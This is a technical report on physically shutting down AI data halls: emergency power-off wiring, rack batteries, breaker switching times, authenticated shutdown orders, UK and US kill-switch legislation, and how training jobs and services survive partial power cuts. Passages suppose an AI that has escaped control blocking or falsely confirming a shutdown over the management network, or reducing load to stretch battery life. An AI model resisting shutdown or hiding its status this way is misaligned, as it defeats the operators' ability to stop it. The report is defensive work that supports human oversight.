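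The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that important networks had suffered a security or operational compromise, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. This is narrower than the US trigger. The minister might be unable to order a shutdown if an AI system had escaped its operators' control but had not yet compromised any of those networks, even though a shutdown would prevent the most harm at that stage.

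The Commons debated the bill on 16 June, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and it went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then proposed a similar clause, listed in the August amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Their clause added duties for companies that deploy AI systems at substantial scale. The table compares their clause with the US bill.

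| | US bill | UK Lords amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Large AI companies | Data-centre operators and large-scale AI providers |
| What they must prepare | The ability to stop or restrict the AI system | Shutdown equipment, secure channels to the minister and regular exercises |
| Report to legislators | After an order, with no deadline | Within seven days of an order |
| Conditions for restarting | None stated | Incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |
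| Maximum penalty | $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions | Two years in prison, a fine or both for failing to meet the duties |

The exercises may be the most useful requirement for someone running a hall, because they would test whether an order reaches the night shift and whether they can carry it out. The restart conditions would also give someone outside the company a say over when the power returns, much as the fire department had in the Emirates.

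The minister, or someone the minister designated, could also gain powers to close premises and turn systems off if they reasonably believed an operator was breaching these duties or might be about to. Sobel's version lets the High Court cancel or change the requirements afterwards and order compensation. The US bill has no compensation provision, which could make a company more inclined to resist an order it considers mistaken.

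The government refused the Lords amendment. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a British switch for a model that runs abroad. Smith (2026) points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. The objection is weaker when the dangerous computation is in a British hall, because cutting the power would stop it there even if copies of the model survived overseas.

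The TechRadar article, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, adds that large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so a general shutdown could do more damage than the incident. It recommends revoking the credentials of the system involved instead. It also argues that shutdown powers would not have prevented recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be true, but the amendment was meant for emergencies already under way. Revoking credentials is the better first step as long as it works. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supported emergency powers as a partial solution in ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*.

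The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and test their models, backed by sanctions. Miller, who runs technology at an AI security company, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. By these accounts, the amendment is mainly for investigation and testing. It does not replace the shutdown power that the government rejected.

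A separate set of government amendments, in the UK Parliament's later Lords list, comes closer to a shutdown power. A minister could direct certain organisations to remove, disable or modify a supplier's goods or facilities if their use created a national security risk. This might cover equipment in a data hall. But each direction must allow a reasonable period for compliance, and the minister must normally consult the organisation and the supplier first, unless that would harm national security. The power looks better suited to removing a risky supplier's equipment than to stopping a hall in minutes.

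MPs were still debating the bill in late November 2026, so operators should check its final text before relying on any of these powers. A hall's own shutdown procedure should work without them.

### Decision time and switching time

An EPO can cut power to a zone within seconds, but deciding to press it can take much longer. OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and if they are still unsure after that, they must pause the agent. That default suits a software pause, but a company would want more evidence before applying it to a breaker, because a power cut is harder to undo.

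Switching off a hall without a button can take a while. The hall without an EPO in the previous section had eight breakers per zone and 32 in total. If one person needs a minute for each breaker, including the walk between them, a zone takes eight minutes and the hall takes 32, about as long as OpenAI allows for the decision. Two people working separately could halve those times, but they would save more by walking to the breakers and checking the labels while the safety team is still deciding.

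Requiring a government order would probably delay the start of a shutdown. Under the US bill, officials would have to establish that an incident had occurred, consult two other parts of government and contact the company, which would then have to contact staff at the hall. An operator that already has grounds to cut the power shouldn't wait for an order.

### A telephone call to the night shift

Suppose an AI developer rents one zone of the model hall, with its own EPO control. The developer's monitor raises an alert at 2:30 am. The responders can't rule out a real incident, so at 3:00 they order a software pause. At 3:05 they still can't confirm that the agents have stopped, and the developer's duty safety lead phones the hall, where two technicians are on shift.

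The technician who answers writes down the caller's name, the zone and the reason, then hangs up. Caller ID is easy to fake and software can imitate a familiar voice, so neither the number nor the voice proves who is calling. At 3:07 the technician rings back on a number from a printed list, using a line that doesn't depend on the hall's network. The safety lead gives a one-time code, and the technician checks it against a sealed paper copy. At 3:10 a second named person at the developer confirms the order from a different number.

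The technicians now know the order is genuine, but they must still check whether they may obey it. Their standing order, the written list of what a shift may do without further approval, allows them to cut power to this zone if both callers confirm that software controls have failed. At 3:14, after warning anyone working in the zone, one of them presses the button. The cut comes 44 minutes after the first alert and nine minutes after the telephone call.

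The safety lead could have shortened this by calling at 2:35 to warn that an order might follow. The technicians could then have checked the caller's identity while the responders investigated, and they would have needed only a final instruction and another code at 3:05.

Without a standing order, the same call could take much longer. The technician rings the site lead, who is asleep. When the lead wakes up, he rings the owner's remote operations centre, where staff want to ask the legal department about the lease. The racks are still running at 3:45, although nobody has refused the order.

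### What the standing order has to settle

It should be short enough to follow at three in the morning, and the site should keep a paper copy near the controls. It has to cover the following:

- The triggers should be facts that the shift can check. "The AI is dangerous" asks a technician to make a judgement they can't make. "The duty safety lead reports that a software stop has failed" doesn't.
- Each person who can give or approve an order needs a deputy with the same authority. Naming roles, with a current list of names and numbers, saves rewriting the order whenever someone changes jobs.
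- Authentication needs a method that still works if the company's network, email and login system are down or compromised. Staff should know what to do if a code fails, and should never accept a new number from the caller.
- The order should specify which zones the shift may cut and whether the aim is to stop computation or to de-energise the equipment. A larger cut can require more senior approval.
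- Silence needs a rule too. If the safety team has given an authenticated warning and then can't be reached, the shift might cut the zone after 15 minutes. An unauthenticated call followed by silence should not trigger a cut, because a hoaxer could arrange both.
- Someone has to approve restoring the power, preferably someone other than the person who wants the job running again.

The shutdown procedure should protect technicians who follow it in good faith, even if the alarm turns out to be false. If staff think a mistaken shutdown will end their careers, they will delay it to ask someone else. They should verify a caller who claims to speak for the government as they would any other caller, by checking with a known contact at the relevant agency.

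### Requiring two people

A two-person rule requires two people to approve a shutdown, which makes hoaxes and rash decisions less likely. If an impostor has a 5% chance of fooling one person, the chance of fooling two who check separately is 0.25%. The benefit mostly disappears if the second person trusts the first instead of checking.

Requiring approval from particular people means that one missing person can block a genuine order. Suppose each approver has a 90% chance of answering within ten minutes. An order that needs one approver fails 10% of the time, and one that needs two fails 19% of the time. Giving both approvers equally reachable deputies lowers the failure rate to about 2%. These figures assume that people miss calls independently, but a telephone network failure would make all of them unreachable at once.

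A two-person rule should apply to approving a loss-of-control order, but one person should be able to press the button. If only two technicians are on shift and one is touching a live conductor, the other has to be able to cut the power alone. This also lets a malicious insider shut down the hall, but someone could die if the button needed two people. Access controls, cameras and a cover with an alarm can reduce the insider risk without slowing a rescue.

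## Pressing the emergency power-off button

A hall without rack batteries stops computing about a tenth of a second after someone presses its emergency power-off (EPO) button. If the racks have batteries that aren't wired to the button, the hall can keep computing for four minutes. The button looks the same from the door in both kinds of hall, so staff need to know beforehand which kind they have.

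### The first tenth of a second

The button switches a small control current, often at 24 volts, rather than the hall's power. This current operates a relay (an electrically controlled switch), which then sends signals along several wires at once.

In the model hall, some of these wires run to the breakers that feed the busways. Each breaker has a shunt trip, a coil that releases a latch when it receives a remote electrical signal. A spring then pulls the contacts apart, opening the breaker. Some rooms instead use a contactor, a heavy relay that disconnects a whole panel of circuits. Stephen Satchell, who took part in the mailing-list discussion Donelan started, recalls contactors opening with a loud bang. In the rooms he worked in, the lights, ordinary sockets and door locks still had power afterward.

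Another wire carries the stop signal to the UPS. Large units usually have a bypass, an electronic switch that connects the racks straight to the incoming supply if the converters fail. The stop signal has to block the bypass as well as the converters, or the UPS may switch the racks to grid power as it would after a fault. A separate trip signal opens the breaker between the UPS and its batteries. Capacitors inside the UPS can hold a dangerous charge for several minutes afterwards, so nobody should open the cabinet straight away.

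If the hall uses one control for both the power and the air conditioning, the remaining wires stop the air conditioning. The fans lose power at once and coast to a halt, while the dampers take seconds to close. Whether the coolant pumps stop too depends on the design.

After the breakers open, the power supplies in the racks still hold a little charge. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, publishes hardware designs that many large data centres use. Its *Open Rack V3 48V PSU Specification* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) requires a 3 kW supply to store enough energy to last 20 milliseconds (ms) at full load. A newer power rack, described at the chip-industry conference Hot Chips (2025), can also keep supplying power for up to 20 ms without a battery.

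The model hall's supplies last longer because the load is spread across two sets. Its eight power shelves can deliver 264 kW, so a 120 kW load uses 45% of their capacity. If they store energy in the same proportion as the 3 kW supply, the stored energy lasts about 44 ms.

| Step | Time for this step | Time since the press |
|---|---|---|
| Button and relay operate | 20 ms (assumed) | 20 ms |
| Shunt trips open the busway breakers | 50 ms (assumed) | 70 ms |
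| Power supplies use up their charge | 20 to 44 ms | 90 to 114 ms |

Relay and breaker times vary by model, so an engineer should replace the two assumed figures with those on the data sheets for the hall's equipment. The signals to the UPS and its batteries don't add to the total time, because they travel in parallel and the open busway breakers have already disconnected the racks from both.

If one control trips all four zones, these times apply to the whole 48 MW. If each zone has its own button and the buttons are 30 seconds' walk apart, one person needs at least 90 seconds to cut power to the whole hall. Putting the buttons together would therefore save much more time than making the breakers a few milliseconds faster.

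### When the racks have batteries

The calculation changes if the EPO opens only the upstream breakers. In the design by Keyhani and colleagues, the power supplies normally hold the rack's bus bar at 51 volts, and the battery is set to 48 volts. When the AC supply is lost, each power supply runs on its stored energy until half is gone, which takes 10 ms at full load. It then lowers its output by 3 volts and the battery takes over, with about 9 ms to spare.

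This happens without a command from any computer. Keyhani and colleagues list as a benefit that power flows "naturally, not with Software control and dependency." The rack therefore responds to an EPO press the same way it would to a power cut.

How long a rack then runs depends on its batteries. Analog Devices' *Smart Battery Backup for Uninterrupted Energy Part 1* gives the Open Rack standard as 15 kW for four minutes per battery unit. Delta's *Battery Backup System* lists a larger shelf that can supply 33 kW for 90 seconds or 24 kW for 240 seconds, even after six years of ageing. Four of these shelves would keep a 120 kW rack running for at least 90 seconds. Five would keep it running for four minutes, making the total time for the hall about 240.1 seconds instead of 0.1.

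The rack could run for longer than that, because new batteries should outlast the six-year figure and a lightly loaded rack drains them more slowly. Based on stored energy alone, the same five shelves could run a rack at 24 kW for 20 minutes. In a loss of control, software could keep itself running longer by reducing the load. If the EPO has also stopped the coolant pumps, heat may shut the processors down first, but this can't be relied on.

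The danger of touching a conductor also depends on the battery's voltage. The 50-volt bus bar is much less likely to give a fatal shock than the 480-volt busway, although a short circuit across the bar can cause severe burns. The power rack at Hot Chips supplies plus and minus 400 volts DC and supports battery backup. If a battery kept that bus live after someone pressed the button, a potentially lethal voltage would remain in the rack.

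### Signals that stop a rack battery

The Open Compute specifications for the power supply and its shelf list no section on emergency power-off in their contents. *Open Rack V3 Power Shelf* (Keyhani, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) requires the power system to keep working normally if its monitoring module fails. That is sensible for reliability, but if the module failed, a stop command that depended on it would not turn the power off.

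Manufacturers have built batteries that accept an EPO signal, but a buyer can't assume that a particular rack includes them. The connection diagram in Vertiv's *12VDC Power System*, which covers an Open Compute rack with battery modules, includes an "EPO Signal" terminal. OmniOn Power (2023) describes a plug-in 48-volt battery with two amber lights that show when someone has activated the EPO.

IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes an older generation of computers that switch to an internal battery and keep running when someone operates the room's EPO. A cable from the room's EPO system to the machine prevents this by disconnecting the battery too. The cable's resistance must not exceed 5 ohms, which limits the thinnest wire IBM allows to about 61 metres. IBM also designed the connector so that, once an installer has set it up for the cable, the machine won't switch on unless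 the cable is attached.

Oracle's *Emergency Power-off Switch* requires an EPO switch for computers with batteries that can supply more than 750 volt-amperes for more than five minutes. A battery that lasts only four minutes at its rated load may still meet this threshold at a lower load. For example, a battery that can supply 15 kW for four minutes stores 1 kWh, enough to supply 750 watts for 80 minutes. The buyer should ask whether the manufacturer applied the threshold at the battery's rated load or at a lower one.

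Wiring the signal to every battery is a lot of work. With five shelves per rack, each zone of the model hall would have 500 shelves and the hall 2,000. One relay in each rack could pass the signal to all five shelves, which leaves 100 long cable runs per zone. If any of those connections comes loose, the rack keeps computing after someone presses the button.

Gerber (2026), summarising an Open Compute white paper, describes today's rack batteries as backup only and expects newer ones to exchange power with the grid as well. More control software will then help determine when a battery discharges, and an independent stop signal should override all of it.

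### One button or one per zone

With one button per zone, an accidental press shuts down 12 MW of computing instead of 48 MW, and firefighters can cut power to just the zones with smoke.

People under pressure can choose the wrong power-off zone, especially if the labels match the electrical drawings and not what they see in the room. If operators lose control of an AI system, separate zones may be a hindrance because one AI job can run across all of them. A reasonable compromise is a button for each zone at its exit and a master control in a staffed or locked room.

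Richard Sawyer, a data-centre consultant, recommended separate buttons for the power distribution units, the air conditioning and the UPS feed to the room (Miller, 2007, *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*). Staff can then stop the racks without stopping the cooling. However, someone unfamiliar with the room has to work out what three buttons do, so the labels should show which one makes the room safe to enter.

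### Wiring the control circuit

Designers have to decide what happens if a control wire breaks. A normally open circuit sends current to trip the breakers, so if a wire breaks, the button stops working and the hall keeps running. A normally closed circuit carries current all the time and trips the breakers when the current stops, so a broken wire shuts down the hall. Huawei's *FusionDC1000A Prefabricated All-in-One Data* (2023), the manual for a modular data centre, describes a battery controller that accepts either kind.

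The second arrangement is safer for people, but a loose screw could shut down 12 MW of computing. Fire alarm systems use a compromise that also suits an EPO. A current too weak to trip anything flows continuously through a normally open circuit, and an alarm sounds if the current stops. The hall keeps running, and staff know to fix the button. This helps only if somebody responds to the alarm, and the control circuit needs its own battery so that it still works in a power cut.

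A bigger choice is whether the signal passes through a network. A networked control lets staff at a remote operations centre shut down the hall, lets engineers redraw the zones without pulling new cable, and records every command. But it depends on switches, controllers and software that can crash or that an intruder can reach. If people lost control of an AI system with access to the building network, it might block the shutdown command or falsely report that the command had worked.

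For that reason the stop signal should run on dedicated wires from the button to the trip coils, UPS and rack batteries, with no computer in between. Monitoring equipment can still use the network, provided it can read the circuit but cannot reset it. If the operations centre needs a remote control, it should be a second route to the same breakers and must never be able to disable the first.

### Covers, delays and fire alarms

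A hinged cover is the cheapest protection against an accidental press, but the wrong cover can itself lead to a shutdown. Finch (2016), in *Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!*, recalls that his workplace fitted a cover after an accidental shutdown, but the part was actually a latch for holding the button down. The staff found out when somebody tried to show that the button was now harder to press by accident and shut the room down again. Finch was replying to Ken Chase, who had described a technician knocking off a cover with his backpack and then triggering the EPO while trying to put it back.

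Sawyer advised making activation "a positive, intentional multi-step action." He also suggested an alarm on the cover, cameras, and signs in the language the cleaners speak. The wording of signs also needs care. One contributor to Donelan's discussion described a company owner who mistook a smudge on the sign for a dash, read it as "emergency power: off", and pressed the button, intending to switch from generators back to the grid.

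A delay gives people time to cancel a mistaken press. It might suit a master switch reserved for losing control of an AI, because staff will already have spent minutes checking the order to use it. The button at the door should have a cover and no delay, because a five-second delay would make the shutdown about 50 times slower, and someone receiving an electric shock can't wait.

The fire alarm panel can also trigger the power cut when a gas fire-suppression system activates. According to EC&M, cutting power may limit the fire's spread and help the gas put it out. The panel can do this even when nobody is in the hall, but a false alarm can also shut down the racks.

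A fire suppression system linked to the EPO can cut the power by accident. In Donelan's discussion, Robert Taylor describes a contractor who unknowingly triggered the EPO in a room of about 20 racks while testing the fire suppression system. Barry Shein reports that a security guard's walkie-talkie once set off a gas system, which his team confirmed by reproducing the fault with the gas on hold. If a panel like that also controls the power, using a walkie-talkie nearby can shut down the hall.

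Requiring two detectors to trigger before the panel cuts power would prevent some false trips. The panel also needs a keyed switch that disables the power cut during tests, with a warning light that stays on until someone turns the switch back.

### Testing without stopping the hall

An EPO can sit unused for years, so faults in it stay hidden. In the late 1970s, managers at a large computer facility decided to test theirs. A contributor to Donelan's discussion who worked there says the staff first powered down the disks and tapes, and then an electrician pressed the button. Everything else kept running because a wire had come loose and the fuse in the EPO circuit had blown.

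Even a small failure rate matters in a hall with many breakers. If each breaker opens 99% of the time when signalled, and failures are independent, all eight breakers in one zone of the model hall would open 92% of the time, and all 32 in the hall only 72% of the time. Because each rack can run on half its power shelves, one stuck breaker could leave 25 racks, or 3 MW, computing at full speed. The separate signal to the UPS provides a second way to stop them.

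Staff can find most of these faults while customers' jobs are running:

- With the trip coils isolated, a technician presses the button and uses a lamp or meter to check that a signal reaches each coil. This tests the wiring but not the breakers.
- In a hall with two feeds to every rack, staff can isolate the coils on one feed and press the button for real. The four busway breakers on the other feed open and the racks carry on. Staff restore the feed and repeat the test the other way round.
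- Technicians can switch the UPS to an external maintenance bypass, which feeds the racks around it, and check that the EPO signal stops the UPS and disconnects its batteries.
- For the rack batteries, staff can choose one rack with nothing important on it, cut its supply and check that the EPO signal stops it.

The test with two feeds may stop a rack that has a faulty shelf, because the remaining four shelves in each rack run at about 91% of their capacity while one feed is off. Staff should check every shelf before the test and wait until both feeds are healthy before testing the second one. At the end, a second person should confirm that nobody has left a coil isolated, since the button would then not work.

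These partial tests can miss a rack that an installer connected to the wrong zone, or a power source missing from the drawings. Only a full press can show that everything stops together. The best time for one is before customers move in, with electric heaters in place of the racks, and then again once the first racks and their batteries are in place. Later, operators can repeat the test during planned shutdowns.

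Staff also need practice at restarting. Another contributor pressed the button in a retired room of about a dozen racks, with permission, to see what would happen. The button worked, but the people there needed 20 minutes to figure out how to turn everything back on.

### California and New York

On 15 April 2007 a disgruntled technician pressed the EPO button at the data centre that controls California's electricity grid. Miller reports that the FBI called it deliberate sabotage. It happened late on a Sunday night, and officials said that the same act during business hours could have disrupted the power grid across the western United States. A cover would have done little to stop an employee who knew what the button did. Better access control or a second control site that could take over might have helped.

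The New York case began at 8:25 pm on 29 August 2021 with a dip in power from the utility, Con Edison. Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button* says the dip lasted only milliseconds. Some mechanical equipment at the subway's Rail Control Center then stopped. At 9:06 pm everything connected to one of the centre's power distribution units lost power because someone had pressed the unit's EPO button, according to the engineering firm HDR. HDR and a second firm, WSP, investigated for the state.

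Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* gives the rest of HDR's timeline. Staff reset the breakers at 10:30 pm, 84 minutes after the press, and all systems were back to normal at 11:15. HDR blamed the delay on how the centre organised its maintenance and on its lack of a proper system for monitoring power distribution. WSP called the time it took to restore the critical equipment "not acceptable."

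Newsday reported that more than 600 riders were stuck on 80 trains, about half of the trains running. Many riders walked out along the tracks, which prolonged the shutdown because crews had to search the tunnels before trains could move. The investigators inferred that someone pressed the button by accident. The governor's office said in a statement quoted by NBC New York that the button "might have been accidentally pressed" because its plastic guard was missing.

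The button controlled only one distribution unit, so smaller shutdown zones don't guarantee a smaller outage. If all the essential systems depend on one unit, pressing its button shuts them all down, just as a button for the whole building would.

### The case for removing the button

Sawyer said in 2007 that "there isn't much good about EPO today." He argued that the button is a single point of failure and that people can die when a data centre goes down. One UPS vendor had counted 20 EPO incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all its UPS failures. Another vendor attributed 26% of failures caused by human error to the EPO, and these often involved suppliers, delivery workers or cleaners. At a financial institution managing $3 trillion, a delivery worker trying to open a door pressed the red button instead of the grey one next to it.

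Donelan designed data centres without an emergency power-off button and found that the design "seemed to be more reliable." He says several technology companies copied his ideas.

The fire service replies that a room without the button is more dangerous for the people in it. The vendors' figures are not enough to settle this, because they cover outages but not the times when pressing the button protected someone. They are also more than 20 years old and don't include the number of buttons in use. Without a button, one person would need about eight minutes to shut down a zone of the model hall, which is far too long for a colleague receiving a shock and a long time for a crew waiting to use hoses.

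Sawyer's argument is strongest for places like a grid control centre, where an outage can itself endanger lives. Less is at stake when the power goes off in an AI hall that mainly trains models, and the possibility of losing control of a model is another reason to have a fast cut-off. Most of the accidents also had cheap remedies, such as a proper cover, a clear sign or moving the button away from the door release. For an AI hall, the evidence favours keeping the button and fixing those faults, although a determined insider could still misuse it.

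## Switching off racks, busways and distribution breakers in groups

Staff can shut down part of a data hall by opening only the breakers that feed it. If the hall has no EPO button, they also shut down the whole room by opening breakers in groups. Even with a button, a selective cut is often better when a leak or a misbehaving job affects only a few racks, because other customers' work continues and the coolant pumps keep running. However, it is slower than pressing the button, and the person doing it has to know which breakers feed which racks.

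### What goes dark at each level

In the model hall, each zone has 100 racks and eight busways. Two busways serve every 25 racks, and each rack has a tap-off box on both. Staff can cut the power at five levels:

| Where to cut | What to open or switch off | What stops | Who can reach it | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone switchboards | All 8 main breakers | 100 racks, 12 MW | Qualified staff with access to the electrical rooms | Common on large breakers |
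| Busway feeds | Both breakers for one pair of busways | 25 racks, 3 MW | The same staff | Common on large breakers |
| Tap-off boxes | 2 breakers | 1 rack, 120 kW | Trained technicians in the hall | Optional |
| Power shelves | 8 shelves | 1 rack, 120 kW | Administrators, or technicians at the rack | Usual |
| Server | 1 compute tray | 4 of the rack's 72 AI processors | Administrators, or technicians at the rack | Usual |

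A 4,000-ampere switchboard can carry about 3.3 MW at 480 V, enough for one of these busways but not two. Each busway therefore has its own switchboard, and opening the board's main breaker has the same effect as opening the busway feed.

Many halls use smaller busways. Vertiv's *High Density Reference Design for AI*, a 7 MW layout for GB200 racks, has 48 busways of 400 amperes each. At that ratio the model hall would have about 330 busways instead of 32, so staff would do better to open the breakers further upstream.

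Tap-off boxes usually hang above the racks, where a technician may need a ladder or an insulated pole to reach the handle. On Schneider Electric's plug-in breakers, the handle shows whether the breaker has tripped, and someone standing on the floor can reset it. This makes the breaker easy to check, but also lets somebody easily turn the rack back on.

Some halls instead use remote power panels, which are cabinets of small breakers near the racks. Staff walk less because the breakers are together. Starline's *Track Busway Product Selection Guide* (2025) promotes overhead busways because staff can add and remove loads easily. In a separate white paper, Starline argues that replacing a breaker in a power panel means shutting down the panel or working on live, exposed parts. This objection is fair for repairs but doesn't apply to switching off a breaker with the cover closed.

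### Why opening one breaker may not stop a rack

A rack with two feeds can run at full speed on one, and some racks have many more. Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109*, another layout for GB200 racks, gives each rack eight 60-ampere feeds, one per power shelf. The feeds come from four separate supplies, labelled A to D.

Suppose a technician is trying to stop a fully loaded 120 kW rack in that hall. Opening both A feeds leaves six shelves, which can deliver 198 kW. Opening the B feeds as well leaves four shelves and 132 kW, so the rack can still run at full speed. Opening the C feeds too leaves 66 kW, so the rack has to shut down or reduce its work.

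A lightly loaded rack can stay on even longer. An example in NVIDIA's cluster management manual (2025) lists an apparently idle GB200 rack drawing 28.5 kW. A single 33 kW shelf could supply that, so the rack might stay on with seven of its eight breakers open. Software that can make a battery last longer by reducing the load could keep a rack running on a missed feed in the same way.

Redundancy further upstream can also keep racks powered after a cut. In another Vertiv design, each rack has two tap-off boxes, as in the model hall, and each group of racks has a primary and a secondary UPS. A static transfer switch electronically moves the load between the two UPSs. If someone opens the output of one UPS, the switch moves the load to the other and the busways stay live. The cut has to be between the transfer switch and the racks.

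The breaker list should show every feed to each rack, and staff should open the breakers for all of them, even if the rack seems to stop before they finish. A rack battery can still keep the rack running afterward, as it can after someone presses the emergency power-off (EPO) button.

### Arc flash

In an arc flash, current jumps through the air between conductors or to earthed metal. The heat, pressure and molten metal can kill someone standing at the cabinet. An arc flash can start when a breaker fails, or when a loose part or dropped tool bridges two conductors.

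The main switchboards in Schneider Electric's design have a short-circuit rating of 65,000 amperes at 480 V, or about 54 MVA, which is more than the normal load of the whole model hall. An arc would usually carry less current than the rating, and the energy that reaches a person also depends on how quickly an upstream breaker stops the arc. Schneider Electric tells designers to analyse the hazard before construction.

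Operating a well-maintained breaker with its doors closed is normally safe, but an untrained person can't tell whether the breaker is in good condition and might open a door that should stay shut. They might also pull a disconnector, a switch that can isolate a dead circuit but may not be able to interrupt a live one safely. Unplugging a tap-off box before opening its breaker is dangerous for the same reason.

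If nobody qualified is on shift, staff should use the EPO or a remote trip, or call an electrician. They shouldn't send a security guard into the electrical room with instructions over the phone. A remote trip is safer for electricians too, because they can stand outside the room while the breaker opens.

### How long it takes by hand

The model hall has 800 tap-off breakers, two for each of its 400 racks. If each breaker takes 10 seconds, including the walk to it, one person needs about 2 hours 13 minutes to open them all. Four people need about 33 minutes if they don't get in each other's way.

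The switchboard breakers are larger and further apart, so the table keeps the earlier assumption of one minute each.

| What staff open | Breakers | One person | Four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every tap-off in the hall | 800 | 2 h 13 min | 33 min |
| Every feed, if each rack has eight | 3,200 | 8 h 53 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Every tap-off in one zone | 200 | 33 min | 8 min |
| Switchboard breakers for one zone | 8 | 8 min | 2 min |
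| Switchboard breakers for the hall | 32 | 32 min | 8 min |

A night shift is unlikely to have four people qualified to operate switchgear, so the last two times in the right-hand column are optimistic. Tripping the breakers as a group, over dedicated wires like those of the EPO, would remove nearly all the walking.

Opening tap-offs makes sense for a few racks. It takes 20 seconds per rack, while opening the two breakers for a pair of busways takes two minutes. If more than six racks on the same pair have to stop, the busway breakers are quicker, but they could also shut down as many as 18 racks that could have stayed on. The incident lead has to decide whether the time saved justifies shutting down the extra racks.

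### Remote commands

Administrators can switch off most AI racks over a network without touching a breaker. NVIDIA's *Power Control* documentation includes commands for one server, a batch of servers, or every server in a rack in a set order. NVIDIA also has a command to turn off a whole power shelf through its management controller, and the controller in Oxide's *Power Shelf and Controller* can switch individual power supplies. Lower-power racks often have power strips with outlets that administrators can switch remotely.

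Sending these commands can be much faster than walking through the hall to switch equipment off by hand. The model hall has 3,200 power shelves. If each command takes five seconds and the software sends 50 at a time, it could switch off every shelf in a little over five minutes. The command time and the batch size are assumptions, and a drill would give better figures.

NVIDIA's recommended response to coolant leaks already uses both remote commands and breakers to cut power. If the cluster management software detects a rack-level leak, it turns off the DC output of the power shelves immediately. The building management system, which controls the power and cooling equipment, then opens every breaker to the rack and closes its liquid valves. For a leak affecting a whole row, NVIDIA recommends opening the breakers to all the racks in the row and stopping the row's coolant distribution unit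 (CDU).

Under the default leak rules in NVIDIA's manual, three leaking devices in a rack are enough to switch off the rack, five in a row of racks to switch off the row, seven in a room to switch off the room, and 11 in the building to switch off the building. An operator could use the same controls to stop a dangerous AI job, after replacing the leak signal with an authenticated order from the people authorised to give one.

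The weakness is the management network, which NVIDIA's user guide for the GB200 (2025) describes as a single network connecting to the management interfaces of the compute trays, switches and power shelves. Someone who controls the main management server can turn racks off but also back on, and so could an AI system with the same access. The leak response also needs a working link between the cluster software and the building system, which exchange a signal every five seconds to confirm the connection.

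A remote command can also fail for ordinary reasons. NVIDIA's software rejects a power command for a rack if another is still in progress, so a routine restart could delay a shutdown. A power-shelf command can end in an error, and a batch command counts as successful only if it worked on every server. The operator has to read the results and send someone to any rack that didn't respond.

Rack batteries are another problem. Unless the software also turns off the battery, switching off the power shelves may only start its countdown.

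If the network still seems trustworthy, the best approach is to send the command while someone walks to the breakers. In HPE's shutdown procedure for its liquid-cooled cabinets, staff turn off the DC power by command, then switch off the cabinet breakers by hand. Lights on the power supplies then stay amber for about 30 seconds. HPE also warns staff not to turn off a CDU that is cooling other equipment, an easy mistake when only half a row has to stop. A server with the "always on" setting described in NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* would restart by itself if power came back, and opening the breakers also protects against this.

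### Stopping a training job

How many racks staff must switch off depends on what the racks are running. In a large training job, each processor usually works on part of the same calculation and waits for the others before continuing. A failure in a single processor, network card or cable stalls the whole job, according to *SHIFT* (2025). Cutting power to one rack can therefore stop a job that fills the hall.

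The training job may not stay stopped for long, because engineers build these systems to recover from faults. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe training at Meta on about 100,000 processors, where they expect a failure every 18 minutes. In the usual arrangement, spare machines replace the failed ones and every processor restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the job's state. This takes up to 10 minutes. The recovery software would treat a switched-off rack as another fault, so cutting power to a few racks might stop the job for only about 10 minutes.

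Cutting power to more racks than there are spares prevents a job from restarting at full size, but it may be able to continue on fewer machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to make this switch in under two minutes on a cluster of 512 processors. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that the company's automatic recovery system identified 38,236 explicit failures in three months, and that one three-month job on 9,600 processors spent up to 97% of its time training productively.

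Newer methods can keep most of a training job running through a partial power cut. Salpekar and colleagues divide the processors into 10 to 20 replicas, groups that each train a full copy of the model on different data and regularly combine their results. If a machine fails, only its replica has to restart, and the others continue after a short stall. In a test with 98,000 processors, the method reduced the stall from 10 minutes to three.

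In the model hall, with 72 processors per rack, a job of that size would fill about 3.4 halls. Each replica would occupy 68 to 136 racks. Cutting power to one 100-rack zone would probably affect two or three replicas at most, and at least seven others could continue. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method, which gives machines overlapping shares of the data so that training can continue when some fail. The paper tests it in simulations of up to 600,000 processors, which is weaker evidence than Meta's test on real machines.

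Stopping one of these jobs permanently means cutting power to all its racks, or cutting power to enough of them and also preventing the software from restarting it elsewhere. The racks may be in different buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training would let many data centres work as one. Meta's system already connects several nearby buildings and can place each replica in a different one.

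### Stopping a service

An AI service that answers users runs as independent copies of the model, each handling its own requests. If half the copies lose power, the service slows down or turns some users away, but the other half keep working. With one copy per rack, the model hall would have 400 copies, and cutting power to 399 racks would still leave one running.

New copies can also start on spare machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the restart time at under 60 seconds, because the machine only has to load the model's weights. A technician opening two tap-offs per rack can stop three racks a minute. If the software starts three replacements a minute, the technician makes no progress until the spare racks run out. Staff should cut power to the spare racks too, usually by opening breakers at the busway or switchboard.

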